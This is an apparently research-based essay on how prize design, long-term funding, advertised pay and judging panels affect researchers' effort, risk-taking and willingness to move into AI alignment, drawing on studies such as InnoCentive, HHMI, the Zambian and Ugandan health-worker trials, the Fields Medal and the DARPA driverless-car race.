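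Before anyone could enter, InnoCentive's staff also helped each firm write a two- or three-page description of its problem that scientists in other fields could understand, with criteria the firm could check solutions against. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider clear criteria essential for this kind of contest. They also think the firms may have favoured unfamiliar approaches because the familiar ones had failed.

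Some alignment problems could meet these conditions, such as finding a faster way to detect a known kind of hidden trigger in a model. Advertising those problems to physicists, statisticians and biologists seems worthwhile. It is much harder to explain to a biologist in three pages what would count as a solution to corrigibility. When an idea comes from another field, a judge might also find it difficult to tell whether it is useful or only seems new because its author doesn't know the literature.

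### One prize or several

Dividing the same prize money differently can change which ideas people try. Suppose a researcher can either write a careful paper that is certain to finish in the top ten but will never come first, or try a risky idea that has a one-in-ten chance of being the best entry and is otherwise worthless.

| How the sponsor divides $50,000 | Expected winnings from the careful paper | Expected winnings from the risky idea |
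|---|---|---|
| One prize of $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Ten prizes of $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

A single prize gives a researcher more reason than ten smaller ones to choose a risky idea over a careful paper. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 184 participants, run with a life sciences company. Some competed for a single prize, and others for the same total shared among the ten best entries. The single prize led to significantly more novel work, and the difference was much larger for teams than for individuals. Team members share the loss if a risky idea fails, which might make them more willing to try one.

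The judges matter too. *The Creativity Contest* (Bol, LaViers and Sandvik, 2021) asked online workers to suggest improvements related to their jobs, and randomly varied the number of prizes and who evaluated the ideas. The results suggest that one large prize judged by experts may bring the best ideas, while many small prizes judged by peers may bring the most ideas. The first design is probably better for a funder with one urgent problem, and the second for a funder looking for promising newcomers.

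If an alignment contest asks for ways to detect deception, a novel method that works is worth far more than a small improvement to an existing one. But experts can disagree for years about whether a novel theory is right. The single prize then goes to whichever risky idea the panel likes, and entrants have a reason to aim for what sounds original. It would also have paid nothing to the nine people who wrote good, careful papers, which the field needs. Awarding several prizes limits the damage from one bad decision and gives more newcomers something to show an employer.

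### Money that allows for failure

A single prize encourages risky ideas only among people who can get by without winning. Long-term funding can encourage risky ideas by continuing to pay people whose first ideas fail. The best-known evidence is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding biomedical research.

During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment got money to wind down their work. A typical NIH grant was shorter, paid for a particular project, and was hard to renew if that project failed.

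Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. A comparison with all NIH grantees would have been unfair because the investigators were already outstanding when the institute chose them. The study gave more weight to the scientists whose earlier records made them most likely to have been chosen by Howard Hughes, then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

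| Type of paper | Estimated effect of Howard Hughes funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +96% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier paper | +35% |

For a scientist who would otherwise have published 50 papers, two of them among the most cited 1%, these estimates imply about 70 papers, four of them in the top 1%. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the rise in both hits and flops as a sign that scientists took more risks. The rise in hits is stronger evidence of this than the rise in flops, because flops grew no faster than total output.

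Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. The institute interviewed candidates and may have seen promise that didn't show in their publication records. It also provided more money, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from tolerating failure. Prestige could also have brought extra citations, but probably not enough to double the number of hits, since investigators' earlier papers saw only a small, brief increase in citations after the appointment.

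The result is more relevant to alignment than most of the contest experiments in one respect, because the scientists chose their own problems and worked on them for years. Nobody had to define success in advance. But the funder still had to choose the right people, and these were scientists with laboratories and long publication records. Alignment has fewer such people, and early impressions of junior researchers can be badly wrong. A funder who gave new graduates five years of support might get a much smaller benefit.

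Five years of support per researcher would also pay for far fewer people. At $8,000 a month, five years of salary cost $480,000, about as much as 11 MATS fellowships. A funder could combine the two by starting with fellowships and then offering several years of support to the fellows who do best. Even the longest MATS extension leaves a researcher little time to recover from a failed first project. If the Howard Hughes results carry over to alignment research, the next step would be to offer a few people five years of support with an easy first review.

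## Does payment weaken other motives or put serious researchers off?

Generous funding seems to have made biomedical scientists more adventurous, but some people worry that money also does harm. They may have any of three things in mind:

- Payment makes a task less enjoyable, so people do less of it once the money stops.
- Payment hides people's motives, so working for a cause no longer shows others that they believe in it.
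- High pay attracts people who care less about the cause.

Suppose a physicist spends her weekends on alignment because she finds it fascinating and thinks it matters, and a funder starts paying her. The work may begin to feel like a job, or her colleagues may assume she does it for the money. Even if neither happens, the money may attract other applicants who don't care about alignment at all. The funder could protect her enjoyment by giving surprise awards, and her reputation by paying her privately. It would still have to select applicants more carefully to avoid funding people who don't care about alignment.

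### Enjoyment

To test whether payment reduces enjoyment, psychologists typically give people an interesting puzzle and pay only some of them to work on it. They then leave everyone alone with the puzzle and other things to do. If the paid group spends less of this free time on the puzzle than the unpaid group, payment has probably reduced their interest in it.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies of rewards and interest. Rewards for taking part reduced people's later voluntary effort by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. The largest of these effects would put a typical rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of unrewarded people for voluntary effort. The effects on how interesting people said they found the task were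 smaller, about 0.15 for the first two kinds of reward. Praise and other positive feedback increased interest.

A contest pays people for doing well, while a stipend pays them mostly for taking part, so these results are no reason to prefer stipends to prizes.

Other psychologists dispute the results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education* (2001). Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied with another analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). They found harm mainly when people already liked the task and expected a reward that depended only loosely on how well they did, and no harm when the reward depended closely on performance.

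The two sides disagree partly about whether to count experiments with dull tasks, which people have little enjoyment of to lose. Experiments with interesting tasks are more relevant to alignment researchers, who mostly like their subject. The most important dispute for prizes is over how rewards for good performance affect motivation on interesting tasks, and it remains unsettled.

Even if the effect is real, it may not last long enough to matter. The experiments measure what people do soon after a reward ends, which resembles, on a small scale, whether contest entrants stay in the field. But someone who stops working on a puzzle after 20 minutes gives up very little, whereas a researcher who leaves alignment gives up colleagues, knowledge and perhaps a career.

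Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, thought psychologists had focused too much on lost enjoyment and too little on performance. They combined 183 sets of results covering more than 212,000 people at work, at school and in sport or other physical activities. People who were more interested in a task performed better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, so interest accounted for roughly 4% to 20% of the differences in performance. Interest still mattered when people also had incentives.

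Interest in the work predicted its quality better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. A funder who wants thousands of test questions therefore has less reason to worry about contributors' motives than one who wants a new theory of how AI models acquire goals.

Interest also mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance, as with a sales commission, and more when the link was indirect, as with a salary. Cerasoli and colleagues describe this as a kind of crowding out, but it doesn't show that the payment made anyone less interested. If a commission makes everybody work hard, differences in interest will explain less of the remaining variation, even if people enjoy the job as much as before. For an alignment funder, the result suggests that choosing people who like the subject matters more for a fellowship than for a contest.

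Small payments may be the riskiest. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students a 50-question test. Students who earned nothing per answer got about 28 right. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel (about three cents) for each correct answer got only about 23 right, while those who earned one or three shekels got about 34. In a second experiment, school pupils collected money for charity door to door. The researchers paid some of them a bonus from separate funds, so the charity still got every donation. Pupils whose bonus was 1% of what they raised collected the least. Those who got 10% collected more, but still less than pupils who got nothing.

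A payment can therefore be large enough to improve work on a test but too small to improve work for a good cause. Alignment research resembles both in some ways. But the AI Alignment Prize drew the most entries in its first round, when the promised money was only about $125 per entry, so small sums don't seem to have kept people away from it. In economists' laboratory experiments, payment also improves performance on average, though only slightly once researchers correct for journals' preference for striking results. The risk that payment makes research less enjoyable is probably not a strong reason to avoid paying alignment researchers, but it is a reason not to offer token amounts.

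### Reputation

Payment can discourage people who enjoy the work as much as ever if they also want others to think well of them. Bénabou and Tirole's model of volunteering and other good deeds explains how. In a simplified version, a person takes part if

a + my + x(A − M) > c

where a is the value she puts on the work itself, y the payment, m how much she cares about money, and c the cost of her time. The rest of the formula is about her reputation. A is what she gains when people conclude that she cares about the cause, M is what she loses when they conclude that she is greedy, and x is how visible her choice is. A larger payment raises my, but it can also lower A and raise M, because people can no longer tell whether she would have done the work for nothing.

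Suppose the work would take $8,000 worth of our physicist's time, and she values doing it for its own sake at $5,000. She values money at face value, so m is one, and all her colleagues will know what she decides.

| Payment | Value of the work to her | Gain in reputation | Total | Does she take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 | No |
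| $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $10,500 | Yes |

The $1,000 payment damages her reputation by an amount worth $2,500 to her, so offering it is worse than offering no payment. If nobody knew about her choice, x would be zero and payment could only encourage her, though she would need more than $3,000 to take part.

In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested whether payment weakens other motives. Students earned money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard for up to five minutes. Some also earned money for themselves. Some worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the group about it afterwards. When the charity was the Red Cross, which most students approved of, paying students made them work harder in private. In public, students already worked hard without payment, and paying them produced no clear improvement.

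In the key-pressing experiment, payment did little to increase people's effort in public, but it also did little harm. Pressing keys for five minutes is an easy way to look generous, so reputation may have mattered more than it would in a decision to spend a year on alignment.

A larger experiment in Uganda found that effort actually fell. *When financial incentives backfire* (2020) compared health workers who sold a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and kept the profits with others who delivered it free. The sellers visited substantially fewer households, although they had more to gain from each visit. Perhaps neighbours think better of someone who brings free medicine than of someone selling it. The sellers also had a harder job, because their customers had to pay, so reputation may not be the whole explanation.

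Ordinary pay is unlikely to make researchers look greedy, because salaries and grants are a normal part of university work. A prize can even improve a winner's reputation. The risk seems greatest with a large, well-publicised payment from a sponsor the researcher's colleagues have never heard of. The sponsor could reduce this risk by letting winners direct the money to their laboratory or a charity, or by announcing the winners without the amounts.

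### Who applies for a well-rewarded job

A job's rewards may affect people deciding whether to apply more than people already doing it. In 2010 the Zambian government created a civil service post, the community health assistant, to replace informal and often unpaid health workers in remote areas. It wanted two assistants in each of 167 communities to visit families, give advice and first aid, and send people to clinics. The health ministry's head of human resources wondered whether people who saw themselves as civil servants would still feel connected to the community.

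Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this with two recruitment posters, neither of which mentioned pay. They randomly assigned each poster to half of the country's 48 participating districts. One poster used the line "gain skills and boost your career" and advertised contact with medical experts and a route to better jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. The other used the line "Want to serve your community?" and advertised the skills to protect family and neighbours from illness and the chance to become a respected local leader.

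The researchers wanted the posters to affect who applied but not how people worked once they had the job, so everyone they hired trained together for a year and heard the same information about careers. To check that this had worked, they asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more beans on career prospects than the others. After the training, there was no significant difference.

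| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed applicants per health post | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Applicants' average exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants' concern for the community | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Recruits' average exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Recruits' concern for the community | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Average household visits in 18 months | About 413 | 319 |

The career poster didn't attract more applicants, but it attracted better-qualified ones. Ashraf and colleagues asked applicants whether they expected to stay and how closely they identified with the community. Judging by their answers, the career poster's applicants seemed to care slightly less about the community, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap came from the weaker applicants, while the best-qualified in both groups cared about the same amount.

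Local panels then chose whom to hire. Having one of the three best exam scores at a health post raised an applicant's chances of being hired by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the most community-minded raised them by 3 to 7 points. Because the panels mostly chose strong candidates, the recruits from the career districts were more skilled and no less caring. If the panels had chosen at random, recruits from the career districts would have scored about 2.46 for concern, compared with 2.54 in the other districts.

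The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months and held nearly twice as many community meetings. Their visits were just as long and they reported working similar hours, so they seem to have organised their time better. Two-thirds of the extra visits were to families they had already seen. The difference in visits was about the same in each six-month period, so it probably didn't come from a burst of ambition soon after hiring.

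Their patients benefited too. Births at health centres rose by 30% and children's health visits by 24% compared with the other districts. In a survey of 738 households, about 16% of young children in the career districts were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere. The evidence for that difference alone is borderline, but the survey's health measures taken together show a clear improvement.

The traits that Ashraf and colleagues could measure, including grades, accounted for only 44% of the difference in visits, so raising the minimum exam score would probably not have brought in the same recruits.

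### Why ability and commitment can go together

The ablest applicants cared as much in both groups because able people have better jobs to turn down. Suppose an alignment post pays $100,000 a year and nobody values working on alignment at more than another $100,000 a year. A programmer who could earn $200,000 elsewhere will apply only if she values the work at the full $100,000.

The employer then raises the salary to $150,000. The ablest applicant is now somebody who could earn $250,000 elsewhere, and he also has to value the work at $100,000 to apply. But the first programmer would now apply even if she valued it at only $50,000. An employer who can identify the ablest applicant gets more skill and no less commitment, while one who picks at random may well hire somebody who cares less about the work.

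Alignment funders are somewhere between these cases, because selectors' early impressions of junior researchers are often wrong. The argument also depends on able people giving something up. If a company pays its safety researchers as much as its other engineers, ability is no longer a sign of commitment, and the company has to assess commitment separately. A $100 million prize would have the same problem, though a sponsor who only wants a solution doesn't need to care why the winner found it.

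The Zambian career poster advertised a career in public health, so it didn't appeal purely to self-interest. Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results only where people know that the job does good. The other poster offered local respect as well as service. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing a career pathway against a mission and some recognition than to comparing money against altruism.

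It is also weak evidence on long-term retention. About 18% of the recruits had apparently stopped making visits after their compulsory first year, with no difference between the groups. But the ministry made people wait two years before applying for higher posts, so the most ambitious could not yet have left for one. By 2019 only five of the 307 people who started work had applied for higher professional training, and three had won places.

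James Wintrup argued in 2021 that the trial showed how randomised experiments can do harm. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it. Whoever is right, few of the trial's recruits had moved up the career ladder, and alignment programmes could easily make a similar promise of advancement. A fellowship that advertises a career in alignment may attract better applicants, but it should also tell them how many jobs there are.

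### When higher pay attracts the wrong people

Another experiment in Uganda had nearly the opposite result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters in villages where it had not worked before. Promoters received no salary for giving health advice and checking on pregnant women and new mothers, but they could earn money by selling soap, salt and other goods. Their earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different sums for the same job.

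Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, tested how advertised pay affects applicants. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some villages saw leaflets advertising at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), while others saw figures of up to 30,000 ($9) or up to 200,000 ($59). The highest figure drew an average of three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest.

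The extra applicants were not the ones BRAC most wanted. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure instead of the lowest, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. When she gave the women BRAC hired a chance to donate privately to a health charity, those from the high-pay villages gave 55% less.

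Deserranno thinks the pay changed what women believed about the job. To test this, she showed the same leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages. Among those who saw the lowest figure, 40% thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money. The highest figure raised this to 47%, but didn't change how difficult women expected the work to be or how many hours they thought it would take. In her account, advertised pay has this effect only when people don't already know the job, because people who know it have better information about what it involves.

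Over two years, promoters from the high-pay villages were 14 percentage points more likely to quit than those from the low-pay villages. Some must have been disappointed, because they had read about earnings that few promoters reached. When Deserranno allowed for how much the women cared about others, the difference in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant, so disappointment may still explain much of it. But the more caring promoters also did better work, and J-PAL reports that BRAC now plays down the earnings and describes the job more as volunteering.

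Two differences help reconcile the experiments. In Zambia, the career poster attracted people with better qualifications, and the panels could see their exam results. In Uganda, applicants' education was about the same at every level of advertised pay, so BRAC lost some commitment without gaining ability. The Zambian poster also made the job look like a step into medicine, while the high advertised pay in Uganda made it look like a sales job.

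Other results suggest that neither pattern is universal. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), cited by Ashraf and colleagues, found that higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as public-spirited. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference among agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, but changes to recruitment had little effect.

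For alignment, advertising a large sum seems riskier than paying well. A funder who leads with the sum tells people who know little about the field that it is a place to make money. The funder could probably attract a better mix of applicants for the same pay by leading with the problem and the career prospects, and giving the salary later in the advertisement.

### Large prizes and small panels

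When the organisers announced the AI Alignment Awards, which offered prizes of up to $100,000, one reader raised a related objection. The reader found that the four judges had published one first-author paper between them at a top machine-learning conference, and that the judge with the clearest credentials in the subject was a doctoral student with ten citations. The reader expected them to judge the entries well, but thought the alignment community would look to outsiders as if it had hundreds of thousands of dollars and not one senior machine-learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

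Another reader, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, objected to combining a large sum with subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community. The reader expected this to look "pretty fishy to established researchers", and thought the damage to the field's relations with mainstream machine learning could offset much of the benefit, even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. The Inverse Scaling Prize used a more precise scoring system, a larger and more varied panel, and reviewers from outside the panel to try to reduce the problem, and the reader thought these helped at least partly.

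The organisers answered that they weren't mainly trying to attract established machine-learning researchers. They had picked judges from the few people who had thought hard about the contest's two problems. They had also asked several machine-learning researchers for comments before the launch, and none had found the contest extremely weird. A third reader was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in their laboratory would react badly if they looked up the judges. The organisers invited suggestions for more judges.

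Neither side had good evidence. People who agree to comment on a contest before its launch probably know the organisers and may be friendlier to it than most researchers. The 60% was one person's guess about one laboratory, and nobody counted how many established researchers considered entering and decided against it.

The readers' objection is mostly about credibility, because they worried about what outsiders would conclude about the sponsor. None of them suggested that $100,000 would crowd out other motives by making alignment less enjoyable or making entrants care less about it. A more distinguished panel would not solve crowding out, because the money would still be there. Yet the readers' remedies were mostly about the judges and the scoring, and one reader called the choice of judges relatively easy to fix.

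The size of the prize still matters, because it makes people wonder who is paying and why. Similarly, women in Uganda who didn't know the job used the advertised pay to guess what it was like. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard of corrigibility may use the prize money and the judges in the same way. If her colleagues share her suspicions, she may also worry that entering would hurt her reputation with them, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

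A sponsor could test how much the prize money and the choice of judges each affect researchers' interest by randomly sending established researchers one of four invitations. Each would offer either $10,000 or $100,000, and name either a panel of alignment specialists or one that also included senior machine-learning researchers. If the larger sum deterred researchers with both panels, the money itself would be the problem. If it deterred them only with the specialist panel and attracted them with the mixed one, the sponsor should offer the larger sum and use the mixed panel.

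Until somebody runs that test, it seems sensible for sponsors to recruit the judges before announcing the prize amount. Senior researchers who decline may explain what they find unconvincing about the contest while the sponsor can still change it. A sponsor who can't persuade any of them to join should probably start with a smaller prize, since offering $100,000 will lead more people to check who the judges are.

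## What moves established researchers to a new subject?

A senior researcher may trust a contest's judges and worry about AI but still stay in her own field. A recent graduate who takes up alignment gives up a salary elsewhere. A professor of statistics who switches also gives up using much of her expertise, and few reviewers in the new field will recognise her name. Her doctoral students still need a supervisor for the subject they came to study. An offer that looks generous to the graduate may therefore give the professor no reason to move.

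### What a change of subject costs

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured part of this disadvantage using millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper from zero, if it cited the same journals in the same proportions as its authors' recent work, to one, if it cited entirely different journals. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it.

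People whose research is going badly may be the most likely to change subject, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. But the penalty also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, and most of them surely moved for other reasons. A low citation count doesn't prove that a paper is bad, since people in the new field may not read an author they have never heard of, but the effect on a professor's career is much the same in either case.

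Lost reputation can't be the whole explanation, because people with hardly any reputation face a penalty too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found this penalty among doctoral applicants who wanted to change discipline. Those admitted were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to write exceptionally successful papers, so admissions staff may have been right to worry about their training.

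A recommendation from someone who published in the target discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. This evidence is only suggestive, since an applicant who has found such a referee may already know more about the field. The result is still encouraging for alignment funders, because an introduction costs very little. An alignment researcher could write a first paper with the statistics professor or vouch for her to reviewers.

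People from distant fields were slightly more likely to win on InnoCentive, even though the students who changed discipline had poor results. An outsider on InnoCentive could win by bringing one method from his own subject, without changing discipline. The economists among the Alignment Project's grantees are in a similar position, since they are applying theory they already know very well. Established researchers have to change much less when a funder asks them for something they can already do.

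### The price of distance

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much research money it takes to move biomedical scientists to a new subject, based on their applications to the NIH. The agency sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and scientists decide whether to apply.

Myers (2019) explains the method in *Scientist led or mission oriented*. He knew how much money each competition offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to its topic, and who had entered. If scientists are equally willing to apply for an expected $1 million on a topic close to their own and an expected $3 million on a more distant one, they must regard the extra distance as equivalent to losing $2 million in research funds.

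Myers estimates that a scientist needs to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. That is far more than any of the NIH's common grants pays, and more than the whole budget of a typical targeted competition. In an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a change of one standard deviation would require an extra $1 million a year, four times the existing funds. He called a change of that size qualitatively small.

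Yet 30% changes are common in his data. Scientists presumably also change direction because they have a new idea, meet a new collaborator or get bored, and a funder who finds such people needn't pay the full amount. The $4 million is also research funding, which a biologist can't take as personal income. And a biologist may have to replace equipment and retrain a laboratory, while a mathematician who moves to alignment theory mostly has to learn a new field, which is slow but needs less money.

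Even so, the Alignment Project's grants average at most £450,000. If the NIH figures are any guide, grants of that size will mostly attract researchers whose work is already close to the topic.

Targeted grants changed what their winners studied, at least for a while. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what the competition had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years. That may be enough for a funder who wants particular results, but a funder who hopes to add people to a field would find that many had gone back to their old subjects.

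In the published paper, Myers concludes that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost of getting scientists to change subjects. In the 2018 version, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

Myers also knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, because funders almost always expect papers. Suppose a university pays our professor $180,000 a year. For $90,000, a funder could buy out half a year of her time to read, visit an alignment group and find out whether she had anything to contribute. $4 million would fund 44 such visits. Most of the visitors would probably return to their old subjects, but at that price the grants would be worthwhile even if only a few stayed in alignment.

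### Subjects that win prizes

A recognition prize may move people who never win it, if it persuades them that a subject is worth working on. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) looked for this effect in 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007.

They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize. Over the ten years before the prize, these five had grown at the same rate as the prizewinning topic on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of newcomers. If the prizewinning topic then grew faster than the others, its earlier growth couldn't explain the difference.

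| Ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Scientists continuing to publish on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists publishing on the topic for the first time | +37% |
| Scientists among the 5% most cited in the discipline | +47% |

If a matched topic attracted 100 newcomers in a year, a prizewinning one would attract about 137. About 63 of them would be publishing their first paper on any topic, and the other 74 would have come from other topics. The rise in highly cited scientists also suggests that established researchers moved, although some may already have been working on the topic and become highly cited as it grew.

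Results varied widely around these averages. About 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their matched topics, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The topic of a single new alignment prize could easily be among the other 40%.

Prize money made little difference. About 45% of the prizes came with cash, which was associated with about 2% more growth in citations after allowing for other features such as the prize's age and visibility. Dividing the cash prizes into larger and smaller ones gave similar results. Prizes confined to one discipline were associated with about 5% more growth in citations. The strongest predictor was how recently the winner had started working on the topic. Topics that were more recent by one standard deviation gained about 14% more newcomers and 15% more citations. These results don't rule out an effect from a $100 million prize, but they provide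 little support for offering one.

Extra grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth either. Among 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH support, NIH funding before the prize was no higher than for similar topics, and it stayed flat afterwards. Private donors or other agencies could have given more.

Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and a topic's growth as non-causal, with good reason. Committee members go to conferences, read drafts and hear gossip, so they may give a prize to a topic because they can see that it is about to take off, which ten years of publication records wouldn't show. The extra growth also began in the year after the prize, and much of the research published that year must have started before the winner was announced. But the gap kept widening for ten years, which fits the view that the prizes also drew people in.

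The study's prizes were also well known enough to have Wikipedia pages, unlike a new alignment award. On some alignment problems, it would be hard to find anyone with ten papers. The results are therefore most encouraging for adding an alignment category to an established prize.

### What Fields medallists do next

Winning a prize can also change what the winner works on. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared Fields medallists, who still had much of their careers ahead of them, with 43 contenders who had won other major awards and whose early work was heavily cited.

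The comparison is fairer because the age limit and the four-year gap between awards meant that luck partly decided who got the medal. According to his obituary in The New York Times, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later. A younger mathematician who had worked with him on related problems won in 2006.

Before age 40, the medallists and the contenders each published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners published between 0.9 and 1.4 fewer papers a year than their earlier record and the contenders' careers would predict. They were 12 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their papers also attracted fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students.

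About half of the fall in medallists' output after the award came from trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics. Medallists and contenders had moved between subjects at similar rates before the award, but afterwards the medallists moved far more. Papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to prepare, so the medallists wrote fewer of them.

The Fields Medal's small cash award can't have paid for much exploration. Borjas and Doran think the medal brought better job offers, more research funding and other opportunities, so winners were free to study whatever they found interesting or to take more risks. They could accept the pivot penalty because a few weak papers in another subject wouldn't make anyone doubt a Fields medallist's ability.

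Some of the other half of the decline may be explained by leisure, or by work that was left out of the counts of mathematics papers. It is also hard to say whether the decline was a loss to the world, because a medallist's ideas might be worth more to biology than another theorem would be to mathematics.

Prizes don't always have this effect. Borjas and Doran discuss another study, which found that economists published more after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. Borjas and Doran suspect that economics committees can recognise a promising line of research before its results come out, so the winners might have done well without the medal. Prizes in Jin and colleagues' data may likewise have gone to topics that would have grown anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much the prizes contributed to that growth.

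An alignment funder could apply the finding about Fields medallists without founding a prize. People who have just won a major award in mathematics, physics or computer science may be unusually ready to try something new, so the funder could invite them to work on an alignment problem in the months after the award. Newly tenured professors might be almost as free, and there are many more of them, though Borjas and Doran did not study them. But the medallists pursued many different interests, so the funder would have to make alignment more interesting than everything else these researchers were free to do.

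### A contest that changed whom people worked with

DARPA's 2005 driverless-car race is better evidence that a contest can affect careers than any alignment contest has produced. Split equally among the 195 teams, the $2 million prize would have been about $10,000 each, too little to pay one engineer for long.

In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, Sigurdson compared scientists who took part in the race with similar scientists who didn't, using a sample of more than 1,600. Over the ten years after the race, participants had 31% more unique co-authors per year than expected from their earlier records and the comparison group. They were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

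The task probably explains much of this. A team needed people who understood engines, sensors, maps and machine learning, and they had to work together for months to make a vehicle that could stay on course. Lieutenant Colonel Scott Wadle, speaking for DARPA in 2014, said the first race had "created a community of innovators". The agency announced the second race one day after the first ended, which gave people whose vehicles had broken down a reason to stay in touch and 18 months to make improvements.

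People who enter such a race may be more sociable or ambitious than colleagues with the same publication record, and matching can't fully correct for that. Having more co-authors also doesn't mean that participants changed subject, since many presumably worked on robots both before and after the race.

Still, researchers who work in a mixed team avoid much of the penalty for changing subject. A sensor specialist could help build a driverless car while still working on sensors, and learn the rest from teammates. Most alignment contests have asked for essays or proposals that one person can write alone. A contest to build a system for supervising AI agents, open only to teams that include both an alignment researcher and somebody from another field, would be more like the DARPA race. It would probably attract fewer entries than an essay contest, but more of the entrants would get to know each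 other.

### Pay and the freedom to publish

Scientists will accept lower pay for conditions they like. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. Firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less on average.

The result appears only when Stern compares offers made to the same person. Suppose one biologist can choose between $100,000 without the right to publish and $75,000 with it, while a more able colleague can choose between $160,000 and $120,000 on the same terms. If the first takes the higher salary and the second takes the job that allows publishing, the one who publishes earns $20,000 more. Comparing only the jobs they accepted would suggest that freedom to publish raises pay, even though each was offered 25% less for the job that allowed it.

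Firms that allow publishing may also have better colleagues or more interesting projects, so part of the discount could reflect those advantages. *The Price of Silence* partly avoided this problem by asking 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing. Their answers varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who wanted to advance scientific knowledge demanded more to give up publishing than those who saw publications mainly as a way to get their next job. More able and better-trained scientists also demanded more.

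A university or charity that lets alignment researchers publish should therefore have an advantage in recruiting some of the people it most wants. At a salary of $200,000, a 25% discount is worth $50,000 a year per researcher, far more than a contest entrant can usually expect to win.

But the pay gap in AI can be much larger than that. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta in the following weeks, although one of them, Lucas Beyer, denied getting a bonus of that size. Altman was talking about a competitor and may have exaggerated. But even a $1 million offer would match the top prizes in most plans for a large alignment contest, and a researcher could accept it without having to win a competition.

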